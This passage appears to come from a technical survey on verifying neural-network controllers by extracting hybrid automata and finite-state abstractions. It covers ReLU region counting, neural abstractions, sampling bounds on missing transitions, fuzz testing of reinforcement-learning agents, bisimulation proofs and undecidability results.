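Model predictive control works like this on a larger scale. At every step it plans a sequence of commands that minimizes a cost subject to limits on the commands and the system's state, then carries out the first command. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and linear limits, the optimal command is a piecewise linear function of the current state. Engineers can compute all the pieces beforehand, an approach called explicit model predictive control. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) builds a network from these pieces in which one can locate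 the nodes responsible for each region. *Feasibility certificates for DeePC* (2026) studies a related controller, written as an implicit neural network. When all of that network's activations are zero, the command is the linear feedback that would be optimal without constraints, so this region is worth naming.

A ReLU network can reproduce such a controller exactly. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that every continuous piecewise linear policy with finitely many regions has an exact ReLU representation. But if a network is only trained to imitate the controller, its region boundaries needn't coincide with the points where constraints become active. Even the controller's meaningful regions can be too numerous to learn. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020) note in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* that the number of regions can grow exponentially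 with the number of constraints.

### How many regions there are

N hidden units have 2^N patterns, but most contradict themselves, like the fourth pattern above. For one layer with n inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. Two units and one input give 1 + 2 = 3, which the saturation example reaches. With 64 units and four inputs the limit is 679,121. That is far below 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, but also far beyond anything a pilot could learn.

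Counting the linear regions of a ReLU network exactly is hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so probably no method is fast in every case. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

Actual controllers can have far fewer regions than the limit allows, and programs for listing them have improved quickly. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts in one region and repeatedly moves to its neighbours. Crossing a facet switches the unit responsible for it on or off, which gives the neighbour's pattern. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this one layer at a time. The second layer subdivides each region of the first independently, so separate processors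 can work on different regions without coordinating. They compared their program with RPM and Relucent, another 2026 tool:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (simulated landing) | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350 s | 1,212 s |
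| Rejoin (aircraft joining a formation) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The LunarLander controller's first layer alone could have up to 5.1 billion regions. These counts apply only to a chosen domain of inputs, and a wider domain might contain more.

Some purposes don't require a list of the linear regions. Karg and Lucia give each unit a yes-or-no variable and use an optimization program to search the activation patterns for the largest possible command. This can prove that a controller respects its limits, but it doesn't produce any modes.

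### From regions to a hybrid automaton

The regions describe only the controller. To describe the closed loop, we need to add the aircraft. If the aircraft follows x_next = Ax + Bu and the controller uses u = Kx + c in some region, then in that region the loop follows

x_next = (A + BK)x + Bc

The loop is therefore also piecewise linear. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that this still holds if the aircraft's own dynamics are piecewise linear.

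A hybrid automaton is a state machine in which each mode also has a rule for how continuous quantities change. The regions supply its parts:

- each region becomes a mode, which lasts while x stays inside the region;
- the local dynamics become the mode's flow, its rule of motion;
- a facet that two regions share becomes a transition, if the flow crosses it.

Suppose the saturation controller sets the rate at which x changes, so that dx/dt = u. In the saturated low mode, x falls at a rate of 1 until it reaches 1/k, where the controller enters the linear mode. The flow at that facet points towards the linear region, so there is no transition back. Likewise, in the saturated high mode, x rises at a rate of 1 until it reaches −1/k and the controller enters the linear mode. The automaton therefore has three modes and two transitions, both into the linear mode, where x decays towards zero.

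If the controller acts only at fixed intervals, shared facets aren't enough to identify the possible transitions between modes. Suppose x_next = x + 2u and k = 2. From x = 0.6 the command is −1, which takes x to −1.4, where the command is 1, which takes x back to 0.6. The loop alternates between the two saturated modes and never enters the linear region between them. An automaton with transitions only between neighbours would miss this oscillation. Chen and colleagues note that analysts need to work out which pairs of modes can follow each other in one step. For 734 regions there are 538,756 ordered pairs to check, counting each region with itself.

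Hybrid automata are also not finite-state machines, because x is still continuous. Dropping x and keeping every possible transition gives a finite over-approximation, but loses information about how long the system stays in a mode.

### Neural Abstractions

Real aircraft don't have piecewise linear dynamics. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, solve this problem by training a ReLU network N to approximate the system's dynamics, dx/dt = f(x). A second program, called an SMT solver, then tries to prove that the error is at most ε everywhere in the domain:

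‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

If it finds a point where the error is larger, training continues with that point and others near it. Once the proof succeeds, the abstraction is

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where d can be any disturbance of that size. Choosing d = f(x) − N(x) at every moment reproduces the real motion exactly, so the abstraction is an over-approximation.

To find the modes, Abate and colleagues check each unit in turn to see whether it can be both on and off in the remaining part of the domain. If only one is possible, they skip the other branch of the search. They include a transition whenever two regions share even a corner, which is faster than checking the flow at each facet and can only add behaviour to the abstraction.

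They tested the method on six small systems, using an existing program, SpaceEx, to check the automata. For comparison, they ran Flow*, an established tool that works on the original equations:

| System | Variables | Hidden units | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 8 | Safe, 215 s | Safe, 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | Safe, 219 s | Safe, 62 s |
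| Exponential | 2 | 14 + 14 | 12 | Safe, 308 s | Error grew too large |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | Safe, 49 s | No result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | Safe, 19 s | No result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | Safe, 59 s | No result |

The last three systems contain roots whose slope becomes infinite at zero, which is a problem for Flow* because it relies on derivatives. The networks also had low error with few regions. For the jet engine, networks with an average of nine regions had an average error bound of 0.11, compared with 1.33 for a regular mesh of eight triangles.

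None of the six systems has a neural controller, and the modes belong to the network that approximates each system. For example, the water tank's level follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, which describes steady inflow and a drain. An operator would see one behaviour, but the automaton has six modes because the network approximates a curve with straight pieces.

Proving the error bound usually took most of the time, including 194 of the 215 seconds for the jet engine. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, sped this up by dividing the domain into boxes and replacing f in each box with a linear formula plus a bound on its error. If the check fails at a point where the true error is acceptable, they split the box and try again. For a spacecraft model with seven variables, they certified a network with three layers of 64 units in 95 seconds,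 while the older method timed out after an hour. Checking the resulting hybrid automaton could still be a bottleneck. Abate and colleagues say the tools for this are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states, and LunarLander's controller alone has 734 regions.

### When a region deserves to be called a mode

Regions formally qualify as modes, since they exclude one another and each has one response. But several regions can have the same response, as in the network that computes the larger of two numbers. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation regions. Two are only half-lines, and the other five use the formulas 0, −x and −y. Three of the five compute −y and can be merged without changing the function. The merged area has an inward corner, however, so a tool that accepts only convex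 regions would need four regions in total, two of them for −y.

*SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) merges regions with the same gradient as it builds a picture of the network. We can't use the gain alone to merge regions that don't touch, because the two saturated modes both have a gain of zero but push in opposite directions. Stargalla and colleagues also correct an earlier algorithm that merged regions with the same formula if they touched at all. To count connected regions properly, they have to share a whole facet. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, instead write a network as the difference between two maxima of linear formulas. The saturation controller becomes

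u = max(−1, −kx) − max(0, −1 − kx)

Any formula that is never the largest in its maximum can go without changing the output.

Trained networks probably have few regions with identical formulas but many with similar ones, which we can also merge if we record the error. The difference between two linear formulas over a bounded polytope is largest at a corner, so checking the corners gives an exact bound δ. A merged mode with the rule u = Kx + c + e, where e is any error of size at most δ, over-approximates the controller on the original regions.

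Similar gains can still produce different behaviour. With x_next = x + u, a gain of −1.9 multiplies the deviation by −0.9 at each step, so it dies out, while a gain of −2.1 multiplies it by −1.1, so it grows. Gains of −0.5 and −0.9 are further apart, but both make the deviation shrink without changing sign. It is therefore better to compare A + BK than K, or to group regions by the behaviour they produce, as in trajectory clustering.

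Regions may need to be grouped differently again to match what the operator sees. An ACAS Xu network scores five possible advisories, such as a strong left turn, and the system issues the best one. A pilot would want to know about the five advisories rather than the 39,835 ways of computing the scores. The advisory can also change inside a region, where two scores cross, so merging whole regions won't exactly recover the area where each advisory is issued.

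A controller may never enter some of its linear regions in operation. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the regions a small network has from those its data fall in. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka find regions by sampling inputs, which can miss small ones. Like an empty cell in a transition table, an unvisited region may still be reachable unless a proof rules it out. In the example with dx/dt = u, a run that starts in the linear region provably stays there if there are no gusts, but a gust could push x past 1/k.

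An operator watching the command can also miss a boundary crossing, because a ReLU network is continuous and neighbouring formulas agree on their shared facet. In the saturation controller, both formulas give −1 at x = 1/k, so the command does not jump there. The controller's response does change, since a small decrease in x changes the command on one side of the boundary and has no effect on the other. The MD-88's crew similarly saw no change in their climb when capture disarmed.

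However, a memoryless network's region depends only on its current inputs, so it can't distinguish an armed capture from a disarmed one unless the armed setting is one of those inputs. Whether a region is a hidden mode depends on whether the operator can see the inputs that determine it.

### Smooth activations

Networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, have no activation regions. The controller u = −tanh(kx) behaves much like the saturation example, but the magnitude of its gain falls gradually from k towards zero, so saturation has no definite starting point. The three-region controller differs from it by at most 0.24, at kx = 1 and kx = −1. Combined with that error bound, the three-region controller gives a valid over-approximation with three modes. A sufficiently tight bound would need more regions, so the number of modes depends on the tolerance.

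The neural controllers that Yarbrough and colleagues tested, for a pendulum and a two-link robot arm, use tanh activations. The regions listed in those tests belong to a separate ReLU network used to prove the system stable, so those regions aren't modes of the controller.

A ReLU copy of a smooth controller, with a certified bound on its error, would have linear regions to list. Mathiesen and colleagues did something similar with a large ReLU network they had trained on a chaotic system with three variables. They trained a copy with 98.4% fewer parameters and verified that its outputs stayed within 0.6 of the original's. The check took 89 hours and covered 3.5 million boxes. Even a certified copy's regions would depend on its size and training as well as on the original network.

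## What abstractions built from observed behaviour leave out

A list of a network's linear regions comes from its weights, so it can be complete within the chosen domain. Most other methods build their machine from runs of the network, so the machine can miss behaviour that didn't occur in those runs. If a mode-confusion analysis finds no surprises in such a machine, the transition that causes one may be missing.

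### How transitions go missing

The recordings may not include a situation, either because it is rare or because they were too short. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) gives an example in which a number between 0 and 1 halves at every step until it is 0.01 or less, then jumps back above one half. With two readings per run from random starting points, only 1% of runs catch the jump, so there is a 37% chance that 100 runs all miss it. A machine built from those runs would show the number staying near zero forever. With nine readings per run, practically every run contains the jump.

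A situation may also be missing from the recordings because the controller steered away from it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. An aircraft controller that never banks steeply produces no recordings of steep turns, so a finite-state machine built from its recordings can't show what the controller would do if a gust rolled the aircraft into one.

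Sometimes the recordings include the relevant situation but not the operator input that matters. In the MD-88 incident, the captain selected vertical speed during the few seconds of levelling-off. Suppose pilots make one selection every ten minutes, levelling-off lasts ten seconds, and there are four equally likely selections. Only about one levelling-off in 240 would then include a vertical speed selection, and there would be a 29% chance that 300 recordings of levelling-off included none. A tester who deliberately tried each selection during levelling-off would need four runs.

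Finally, the abstraction can merge a situation with something else even when the recordings contain it. This probably happened in Breakout, where Koul and colleagues' machines scored about half as much as the network because of poor reconstruction of rare moments. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The quantized network didn't press it, and the game timed out.

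An autoencoder is trained to keep its average error low, and a moment that occurs once per board hardly affects that average. If it is one step in 2,000, an error ten times the usual size at that step raises the average by less than half a percent. The transition table has no empty cell to show that information was lost, because the table is built by running the quantized network. It records what that network does after the first board, which differs from what the original network does.

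### Estimating how much is missing

If a transition occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about

3/n

because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. If a transition is absent from 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most 0.3% of runs. A limit of one in a billion, the kind of rate that aviation rules set for catastrophic failures, would take three billion runs. Only whole runs count towards n, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

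This rule works for a single transition named in advance. It also works for new transitions in general if we test a finished machine on n fresh runs, but not if we reuse the runs that built the machine. Suppose a controller has 50 rare transitions, each of which occurs in 0.1% of runs. After 1,000 runs, about 18 of them will be missing from the machine, and about 1.8% of future runs will contain at least one of them, which is six times the 0.3% we would get from the rule.

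The Good-Turing estimate is designed for this case. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) defines it as the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. In the example, about 18 of the 50 transitions will appear in exactly one run, so the estimate is 18/1,000, or 1.8%, which is correct. It works because a transition seen in only one run would have been new if that run had come last.

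The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n to 0.62/n. For 1,000 samples, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the worst case. The estimate also gives only a total, so it can't show how likely any particular missing transition is. *STADS* (2018) uses the estimate in software testing as an upper limit on the risk that a series of tests that found no errors has missed one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations seen too few times to support a reliable prediction, which would include a transition recorded only once.

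Random tests can also stand in for the equivalence queries in Angluin's L* algorithm. da Silva and Yovine give the number of tests for the i-th query as

n_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

where ε is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement and δ is the acceptable risk of approving a machine that exceeds it. The term i ln 2 halves the risk at each query, so that the total over all queries stays below δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 3,689 tests and the tenth needs 9,928. Ten queries need at most about 68,000 tests, which is easy for a string recognizer but slow for a flight simulator.

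### Every bound depends on what was sampled

All these figures describe future runs drawn in the same way as the recorded ones. If a deterministic Atari game always starts the same way, all 1,000 recorded runs are identical, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That estimate is correct for another run from the same start, but it doesn't apply to a game in which the ball starts somewhere else.

Coppola and colleagues build this kind of bound into the abstraction itself. They trained a policy to reach a target on a map without hitting obstacles, then ran it 10,000 times from random positions. For 40 steps in each run, they recorded only whether the agent was in free space, in an obstacle or at the target. Each distinct sequence of 27 consecutive labels became a state, which gave 27 states. This guaranteed that the policy reaches the target safely from at least 99.59% of starting positions,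 with a one in 10^12 chance that the sample was misleading enough to make this false. But the policy could still fail every time from a corner that makes up 0.4% of the map, so the guarantee is of little use to operators who usually start there.

Bounds on single steps don't simply combine into a bound on a whole run. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024), which extends the approach to systems with control inputs, warns that chaining separately sampled steps breaks the guarantee. After one step, the system is no longer distributed like the random starting points. For example, most points in a region may lead to safety, while every run that enters the region arrives in its dangerous part.

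A hidden assumption can undermine a bound in the same way. When da Silva and Yovine's learner treated all unbalanced strings of parentheses as rejected by a transformer, it stopped after 136 queries with a two-state machine. When the learner instead queried the transformer on those strings, the machine grew to 53 states. The two-state machine had passed its random tests because the tests relied on the same assumption.

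### Noise and deliberate search

The simplest remedy is to add random actions while recording. Koul and colleagues did this for Breakout, making 30% of actions random. They report that it made the autoencoders more robust but don't measure by how much, and the machines still failed after the first board. Random actions add situations close to the policy's usual path, but can make a long, skilful sequence less likely. With four actions to choose from and this much noise, the action taken matches the policy's choice at 77.5% of steps, so the chance of 20 matches in a row is only 0.6%.

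Fuzzing is a more directed search, in which a program repeatedly varies the starting conditions to find failures. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five fuzzers and plain random testing 12 hours each. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable policy could avoid it. They also clustered the paths that led to crashes, to estimate how many kinds there were. These are the averages for a two-legged robot and for the driving simulator CARLA:

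| Method | What guides the search | Robot: crashes | Robot: kinds | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Sensitivity to small changes | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Variety of behaviour | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | A generator of unusual starts | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | Novelty | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
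| SeqDivFuzz | State coverage | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

For finding missing states, the variety of crashes matters more than their number. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two clusters, probably the fewest this clustering method can report. G-Model found about a third fewer crashes, but they fell into five times as many clusters. On the robot, random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers and nearly the most kinds of crash, so it is a sensible place to start. The starting conditions that led to crashes had almost no overlap between methods, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

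Rankings of fuzzers are not very stable. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduced CureFuzz and reported that it found 658 crashes of the robot, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz and found the opposite order.

Many search methods look for low rewards, which gives them little guidance when the agent performs well. In CartPole, for example, every successful run earns the same reward. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) instead tests the hardest tasks first, such as a pole that starts with a high velocity, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. This took less than half the effort of random testing. The method depends on people knowing what is hard for the agent, but agents sometimes fail at easy tasks after succeeding at difficult ones.

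A search for crashes can also find other behaviour. He et al. trained rival agents on logs from such a search. These agents outscored the original agents from an average of 2,518 starting positions per environment, 50.2% more than the baseline methods found.

Adversarial methods alter what the controller observes, often by using its gradients to find the change that most reduces the probability of its best action. This can expose responses to faulty sensors, but may also add states that no real flight would reach. Kang and colleagues describe these methods as slow and leave them out of their comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether adversarial methods find more than fuzzing does.

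Runs from any directed search are also unsuitable for the 3/n rule or the Good-Turing estimate, because they are selected for their results. An analyst can add what the search finds to the machine, but needs a separate set of random runs to estimate what is still missing.

### Coverage of the abstract states

Testers can also measure how much of the machine their tests have exercised and aim new tests at the rest. *DeepCruiser* (2018) defines state coverage and transition coverage on an abstract model of a recurrent network. By a similar measure, MELA's autopilot model for a pitch-controlled climb covers two thirds of its table, and new tests could target the 53 empty entries. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys many variants, including one that divides the range of each memory cell into intervals and counts how many intervals the tests reach.

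Coverage measures only the states and transitions in the extracted abstraction, so it can be complete even when the abstraction is missing a state. For example, if the recordings of the recognizer that accepts strings without 000 include no string containing 000, minimization leaves a single state that accepts everything. Two short tests then cover that state and all its transitions, although the rejecting state is missing.

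When nobody knows how many states there are, the percentage needs an assumed total. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests AI agents, uses

coverage = 1 − e^(−s/λ)

where s is the number of distinct states seen and λ is the number expected. If we expect 50 states and find 150, the score is 95%. If the agent actually has 500, we have seen only 30% of them.

With a fixed grid, the total number of cells is known, but the percentage reached depends on their size. After 12 hours of testing the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, CureFuzz had reached 11% of the cells with five intervals per dimension and 1.2% with ten. Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to reach, so neither figure shows how many reachable cells it missed.

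In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the coverage-guided fuzzer, SeqDivFuzz, found the fewest crashes on both tasks in the table, partly because calculating coverage took a long time. But when they retrained the robot's policy on each method's crashes in turn, only SeqDivFuzz's crashes made the policy more robust against all six methods, reducing the number each found by between 2% and 79.5%. A small, varied set of failures may therefore be more useful for repair than a large, repetitive one.

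### Leaving the gaps open

An analyst can also mark an empty cell "unknown" instead of letting minimization fill it. The model checker then treats every continuation as possible, including a move to a state that nobody has seen. *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (2016) describes three possible results of such a check: a property is true if it holds however the gaps are filled, false if the known part already violates it, and unknown if the answer depends on a gap. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) applies three-valued logic to probabilistic models.

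Suppose we know states A, B and C of the recognizer but have never seen what happens after a third 0:

- "It accepts every string without 000" is true, because those strings never reach the gap.
- "It rejects 1001" is false, because the known transitions accept that string.
- "It never rejects anything" is unknown. The table without the missing transition would have made this true.

The third answer includes the string that leads to the gap, 000. Running the network on it fills the cell and reveals state D. The check identifies which string to run next, but does not find new behaviour by itself.

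With many gaps, almost every answer will be unknown. Lu and Liu's table for an underwater platform was almost entirely empty, so a checker that allowed every continuation could prove very little. Coppola and colleagues use a milder rule, adding all possible continuations only to states with no recorded ones. This removes dead ends, but if the recordings show one continuation from a state and miss another, the abstraction still omits the missed one.

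Marking gaps also works only where the table has an empty cell, and in Breakout the cell was filled with the wrong content. A filled cell can also omit a second outcome if the mapper always turns an input symbol into the same value.

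## Measuring and proving that an abstraction is faithful

Since even a full transition table can be wrong, the conclusions that carry over from the machine to the network depend on how someone has compared the two. These are the claims a comparison can support, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Equal task score | Using the machine in place of the network for that task |
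| Agreement on actions | Predicting the network's next action in situations like those tested |
| Agreement on whole trajectories | Predicting complete runs that start like those tested |
| Correct response to interventions | Predicting what follows a change to the network's memory, for the kinds of change tested |
| Simulation | Concluding that the network never does something because the machine can't |
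| Bisimulation | Concluding as well that the network can do something because the machine can |

Tests can support the claims up to and including those about interventions, but claims of simulation or bisimulation need a proof that covers every state. The score is a weak guide to whether an abstraction is faithful, as the two readings of Pong showed.

### Agreement per step and per run

A machine that chooses the network's action at 99% of steps sounds accurate. If its errors were independent, however, the chance of a 1,000-step run with no disagreement would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The chance of a run with no disagreement rises quickly as agreement per step improves:

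| Agreement per step | Run of 100 steps | Run of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors tend to cluster, and per-step agreement doesn't show how they are distributed across runs. Agreement of 99% per step could mean that every run contains exactly ten disagreements, so that no run matches completely, or that all the disagreements fall in 1% of the runs and the other 99% match completely. It is therefore better to count the runs that match completely, as MELA's conformance measure does.

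The test result also depends on whether the network or the machine flies the aircraft. If the network flies and the machine only predicts, the machine is tested only in situations that the network's actions lead to. If the machine flies, its first action that differs from the network's may take the aircraft somewhere the network would never have gone, where the two may disagree much more. Marzari and colleagues note that safety checks have a similar problem, because a policy that is robust at every step can still fail over a long run as errors compound.

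A single disagreement may be harmless or, like the missed button press in Breakout, end the game.

### Changing the state

An intervention swaps one hidden vector for another, as in the tests on clusters of transformer activations. For a recurrent network, we make the swap partway through a run, continue the run for several steps to test the transitions, and compare the later outputs with the machine's table.

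In the toy memory for strings without 000, swapping values within a state can reveal a badly placed boundary. If the boundary between A and B is moved down to 0.1, the values 0.125 (after 001) and 0.25 (after 0) both count as B. Replacing 0.125 with 0.25 and then feeding in 00 leaves the memory at 0.75 instead of 0.625, so it rejects a string it would have accepted. State B therefore combines two situations that need to be separate. With the boundary back at 0.25, no swap within a state changes any later verdict.

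The same test on an untrained network is a useful control. Even then, the test covers only the pairs of vectors that someone tried.

### Simulation and bisimulation

A proof that covers all states needs the network and the machine to be described in the same format. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, a transition system. It consists of states, the possible moves between them, the starting states, and labels that list the facts true in each state (here, the outputs).

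Let R be a relation that pairs states h of the network with states s of the machine. R is a simulation if it meets three conditions:

1. R pairs every starting state of the network with a starting state of the machine.
2. Paired states have the same output.
3. If R pairs h with s, and the network moves from h to h′ on input x, then the machine can move from s to some s′ on x, and R pairs h′ with s′.

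A bisimulation also meets the first and third conditions with the network and the machine swapped, so each can match every move of the other. *$S^3$* (2026) gives nearly the same requirements for a sound finite abstraction, which must contain all the states, starting states and one-step transitions of the real system.

Here is the toy memory's table with the badly placed boundary, built by working out where each whole interval goes:

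| State | Values of h | Values after a 0 | Next state on 0 | Values after a 1 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.35 | B | 0 to 0.025 | A |
| B | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.75 | B or C | 0.025 to 0.125 | A or B |
| C | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | D | 0.125 to 0.1875 | B |
| D | 0.75 to 1 | 1 | D | 0.75 to 1 | D |

(Each interval for A, B and C excludes its upper end.) Suppose we want to show that reading a 1 never turns acceptance into rejection. In the table, a 1 leads from A, B and C only to A or B, which both accept, so the machine never makes this change. The machine can match any run of the memory one step at a time, starting from paired states and producing the same outputs. If the memory ever went from acceptance to rejection on a 1, the machine would too, so the claim holds for the memory on strings of every length.

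If the machine can do something, that doesn't mean the memory can. The machine can reject 00100 by going through A, B, C, B, C and D, but the memory ends that string at 0.625 and accepts it. The relation isn't a bisimulation because the machine can move from B to C on a 0, but a memory at 0.125, which is in B, can't. With the boundary at 0.25, every entry has one destination and the relation is a bisimulation.

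L* and the quantized bottleneck also produce tables with one destination per entry. If such a table is complete and simulates a deterministic network, the two are also bisimilar, because the machine has only one move for the network to match. One wrong transition in a reachable state can therefore break both simulation and bisimulation. An analyst who wants a sound but inexact machine has to allow several destinations per entry.

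A machine that allows too many transitions is useless. For example, a machine with one state per action and a transition between every pair of states simulates every policy with those actions, so it can't predict what any particular one will do. A proof of simulation is therefore more informative with a count of the machine's transitions or a measure of how often its violations are spurious.

### Approximate bisimulation

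Requiring identical outputs is too strict when the output is a number such as altitude. The control theorists Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation for this case. The outputs of paired states may differ by up to ε, and each system must be able to match the other's moves so that the states they reach are also paired. If the machine's altitude never exceeds 4,900 feet and ε is 50 feet, the aircraft never exceeds 4,950 feet.

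The bound is easy to find when each update brings different memories closer together:

‖g(h, x) − g(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖, with λ < 1

Suppose the machine rounds the memory to the nearest point on a grid at every step, with a rounding error of at most η. An error e then becomes at most λe + η at the next step, so the error never exceeds η/(1 − λ). With η = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 for λ = 0.5 and 0.1 for λ = 0.9. At this precision, a hidden unit with values from 0 to 1 needs about 50 grid points, and ten such units need about 10^17.

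If updates can move memories further apart, the error may grow without limit. For example, if each step multiplies differences by 4, a difference of one millionth exceeds 1 after ten steps.

Switches between modes cause the same trouble, because two nearly equal states on either side of a switch can have very different futures. In the toy memory, an input of 1 changes a state of 0.74 to 0.185 but leaves a state of 0.76 unchanged. Modes such as "armed" and "disarmed" also have no usefully small distance between them. Approximate bisimulation therefore suits the continuous motion within a mode better than the mode changes that confuse pilots.

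### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide whether any given recurrent language model with ReLU units and exact arithmetic matches any given finite-state machine. Their proof uses only one symbol, a, and a one-state automaton that gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2^(n+1). They build a network that runs a given computer program in its hidden state and gives the same probabilities as the automaton until the program halts. The network and the automaton match on every string exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

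It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between them either, since a distance is zero only when the two match. Some restricted questions do have answers:

| Question | Networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do they match on every string? | All with ReLU units | Undecidable |
| How far apart are they? | All with ReLU units | Not computable |
| Do they match on every string up to length m? | All with ReLU units | Decidable, but EXP-hard |
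| Does any string's probability differ by more than c? | Those whose probabilities add up to 1 | Decidable |
| Does any string up to length m differ by more than c? | Those whose probabilities add up to 1 | Decidable, but NP-hard |

EXP-hard means that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, measured here against the number of digits in m. Whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than c on any string is decidable, because a program can list strings until they account for at least 1 − c of the probability under both models. No remaining string can then differ by more than c.

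The NP-hardness result holds even at finite precision, with two bits for each weight and hidden unit. But the network in that proof doesn't use its history. The hardness comes from an automaton with many possible paths for each string, so the proof doesn't apply to deterministic machines like those L* extracts.

Comparing two extracted machines is much easier than comparing two recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that equivalence is undecidable for two recurrent networks, but gives a running time proportional to |Σ|(n₁ + n₂)³ for two deterministic weighted automata, where |Σ| is the number of symbols and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of states. With ten symbols and 100 states each, that is about 80 million operations. Bollig shows that it is undecidable even whether a recurrent network accepts at least one string.

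These limits apply even to small networks. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks that have at most four units per layer and take their own output as their next input, much as a closed loop does. They asked whether such a network can get from one box of states to another. With no limit on the number of steps, this is undecidable. If the limit is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. If the limit is written in unary, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.

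Bournez and colleagues' construction stores a computer's memory in the digits of a few numbers and multiplies by 4 to read each new digit, so it depends on updates that spread states apart. They believe the problem is easier for networks that never spread states apart, but they haven't proved it. They also point out that worst-case results don't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

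A recurrent network on a real computer is a finite automaton, so all these questions are decidable in principle, but it has far too many states for that to help. Even for a single pass through a feedforward network, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) leaves open whether polynomial memory is always enough for verification with general floating-point numbers.

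### Building a sound abstraction of a closed loop

A proof about one particular network is still possible if the verifier may sometimes answer "inconclusive". The usual method constructs a simulation of the controller and its plant (the aircraft or other thing it controls):

1. Divide the plant's states into a grid of cells. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) adds one more state for everything outside the grid, so that runs can't disappear from the model by leaving it.
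2. Use a network verifier to bound the controller's output over each whole cell.
3. Bound where the plant can go in one step from that cell under any of those outputs.
4. Add a transition to every cell that these bounds touch.

The table for the toy memory came from the same procedure. *Neural Abstractions* gets a similar guarantee by bounding the error of a network that approximates the plant.

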